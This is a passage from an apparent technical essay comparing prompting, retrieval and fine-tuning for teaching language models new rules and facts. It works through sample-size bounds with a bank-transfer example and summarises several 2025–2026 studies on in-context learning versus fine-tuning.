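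With *k* basic concepts there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. If the store contains *n* of them, the retrieval system gets those right by looking them up. On the others it has to work from related examples, and *a* is its best possible accuracy there. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) · *a*

If the system may be wrong on a share *d* of all pairs, this has to be at least 1 − *d*. Solving for *n* gives

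*n* ≥ ((1 − *d* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)) · *k*(*k* − 1)/2

With 50 accounts, *a* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, the fraction is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the store needs at least 919 different pairs out of the 1,225. If the bank recorded transfers at random, it would need about 1,700 transfers on average to cover that many pairs, because many would repeat. Doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

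The trained system needs a number of examples on the order of

(*D* · log(1/*d*) + log(1/*b*)) / *d*

where *b* is the allowed chance that training fails and *D* measures the variety of rules the learner has to choose between. The number of accounts doesn't appear, although *D* may grow with it. Xu and colleagues give an extreme case. Number the accounts, and let the fee for accounts *u* and *v* be the remainder of *u* · *v* + *c* after division by a prime, say 101. If the fee between accounts 7 and 20 is 52, then *c* must be 13, because 140 leaves a remainder of 39. That one example settles all 1,225 fees.

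The theorem's upper bound applies to a learner suited to the right family of rules, and the theorem doesn't show that a fine-tuned language model is one. The learner in the example already knows the form of the rule and lacks only *c*. A capable language model given the same information could also work out *c* from one example in its prompt. Without that information, fine-tuning on one transfer, or even a hundred, isn't guaranteed to find the rule.

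The lower bound weakens as the model gets better at inferring the rule from its prompt:

| Accuracy on pairs not stored (*a*) | Stored pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,103 |
| 0.6 | 919 |
| 0.8 | 613 |
| 0.85 | 409 |
| 0.9 or more | no minimum |

Once *a* reaches 1 − *d*, the model meets the target on pairs it has never seen, and the theorem no longer separates the two systems. Xu and colleagues say this and note that a developer can measure *a* on held-out pairs. SCAN looks like a case where *a* is that high, since step-by-step prompting nearly solved it. If someone knows the rule, writing it in the prompt has the same effect.

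At the other extreme, the fees may follow no rule. *D* then equals the number of pairs, and the trained system also has to see nearly all of them. Under the theorem, training therefore has an advantage only when a rule exists, the learner can find it from a modest number of examples, and the model can't infer it from the prompt. Xu and colleagues did not test a leading model to find out how common such tasks are.

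### Comparisons on equal data

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put prompts and fine-tuning on one scale, the number of bits each saves in predicting a new answer. On average,

bits saved = information stored about the answer + correction of general expectations − loss in using what is stored

The middle term covers things like the format and the range of possible labels, so demonstrations can help even when their labels are random. If all the examples fit in the window, the prompt contains all their information. Fine-tuning can do better only by using that information more effectively, so its advantage can't exceed the prompt's loss in the last term.

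Chlon and Huang also compared learners on equal data, mostly on tasks that don't involve language. On two tables, a network that reads labelled rows in its context always beat decision trees trained on the same 128 rows. At predicting air pressure on wings, a trained network always beat the in-context learner with 128 designs, but with 32 designs the in-context learner won in two out of three runs.

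Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open language models with up to 13 billion weights. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols and used the same strings for fine-tuning and in-context learning. They then scored how well each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with one error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

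Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough strings, such as 512. With prompts of up to 32 strings, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher, and the gap grew with more strings. But when the researchers changed rules in the test grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. Prompting did worst on strings of tokens that the model had barely seen in its original training. Private product codes usually consist of ordinary letters and digits, so they should cause less trouble.

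The result is different for facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. For example, from "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. In a test about invented celebrities, the training sentences gave the name before the description, and the model had to supply the name from the description. On this test, it was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

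Prompting also did better at combining two facts into a conclusion. Its advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a large, connected body of knowledge, where other sentences could support the reversed fact. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning did better on some tests.

These findings are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues. Their main test, like the task of sorting bank messages, uses more cases of the kind in the training data. If a bank also wants to ask which products T4 handles, the model has to reverse what it learned, and plain fine-tuning on the routing examples may not be enough.

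Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. Fine-tuning on both the original data and this generated text often beat prompting. Trained caches use a similar step, since their training conversations also come from a model with the text in its prompt.

In a smaller experiment relevant to the theorem, a model had to transform formulas by invented rules and was tested on combinations of rules that the examples didn't show. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving, which fits the theorem's description of a trained learner. But performance was very similar on new and familiar combinations, so missing combinations were not the main obstacle.

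### Training with the answers in the prompt

A developer can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model on prompts that already include retrieved material. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents placed before each question. None, four or all eight of the documents came from the question's field.

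Models trained with more relevant documents answered better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none. The number of documents in training was always eight, so length alone can't explain this. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model has less reason to store information in its weights when it can find what it needs in the prompt. They prove that a longer context can never increase the amount of information the weights must hold, since a model could always ignore the extra text. The experiments suggest that models do store less, though the proof shows only that they could.

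They found a similar pattern when they trained small models from scratch on the same amount of text with different context lengths. Accuracy on knowledge questions without supporting text peaked at a training length of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. A bank that always includes the right procedure in the prompt during fine-tuning should therefore expect more errors when its search fails to find that procedure. If it wants the model to handle those failures, it should include some training cases without the procedure.

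The choice of demonstrations during training matters too. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports experiments on translation, database queries and semantic parsing with four open models. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from related ones later. Models trained with similar demonstrations copied more and did worse on inputs without close neighbours, much as T5 did in Levy and colleagues' experiments. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations, within each prompt and across training batches, avoided both problems.
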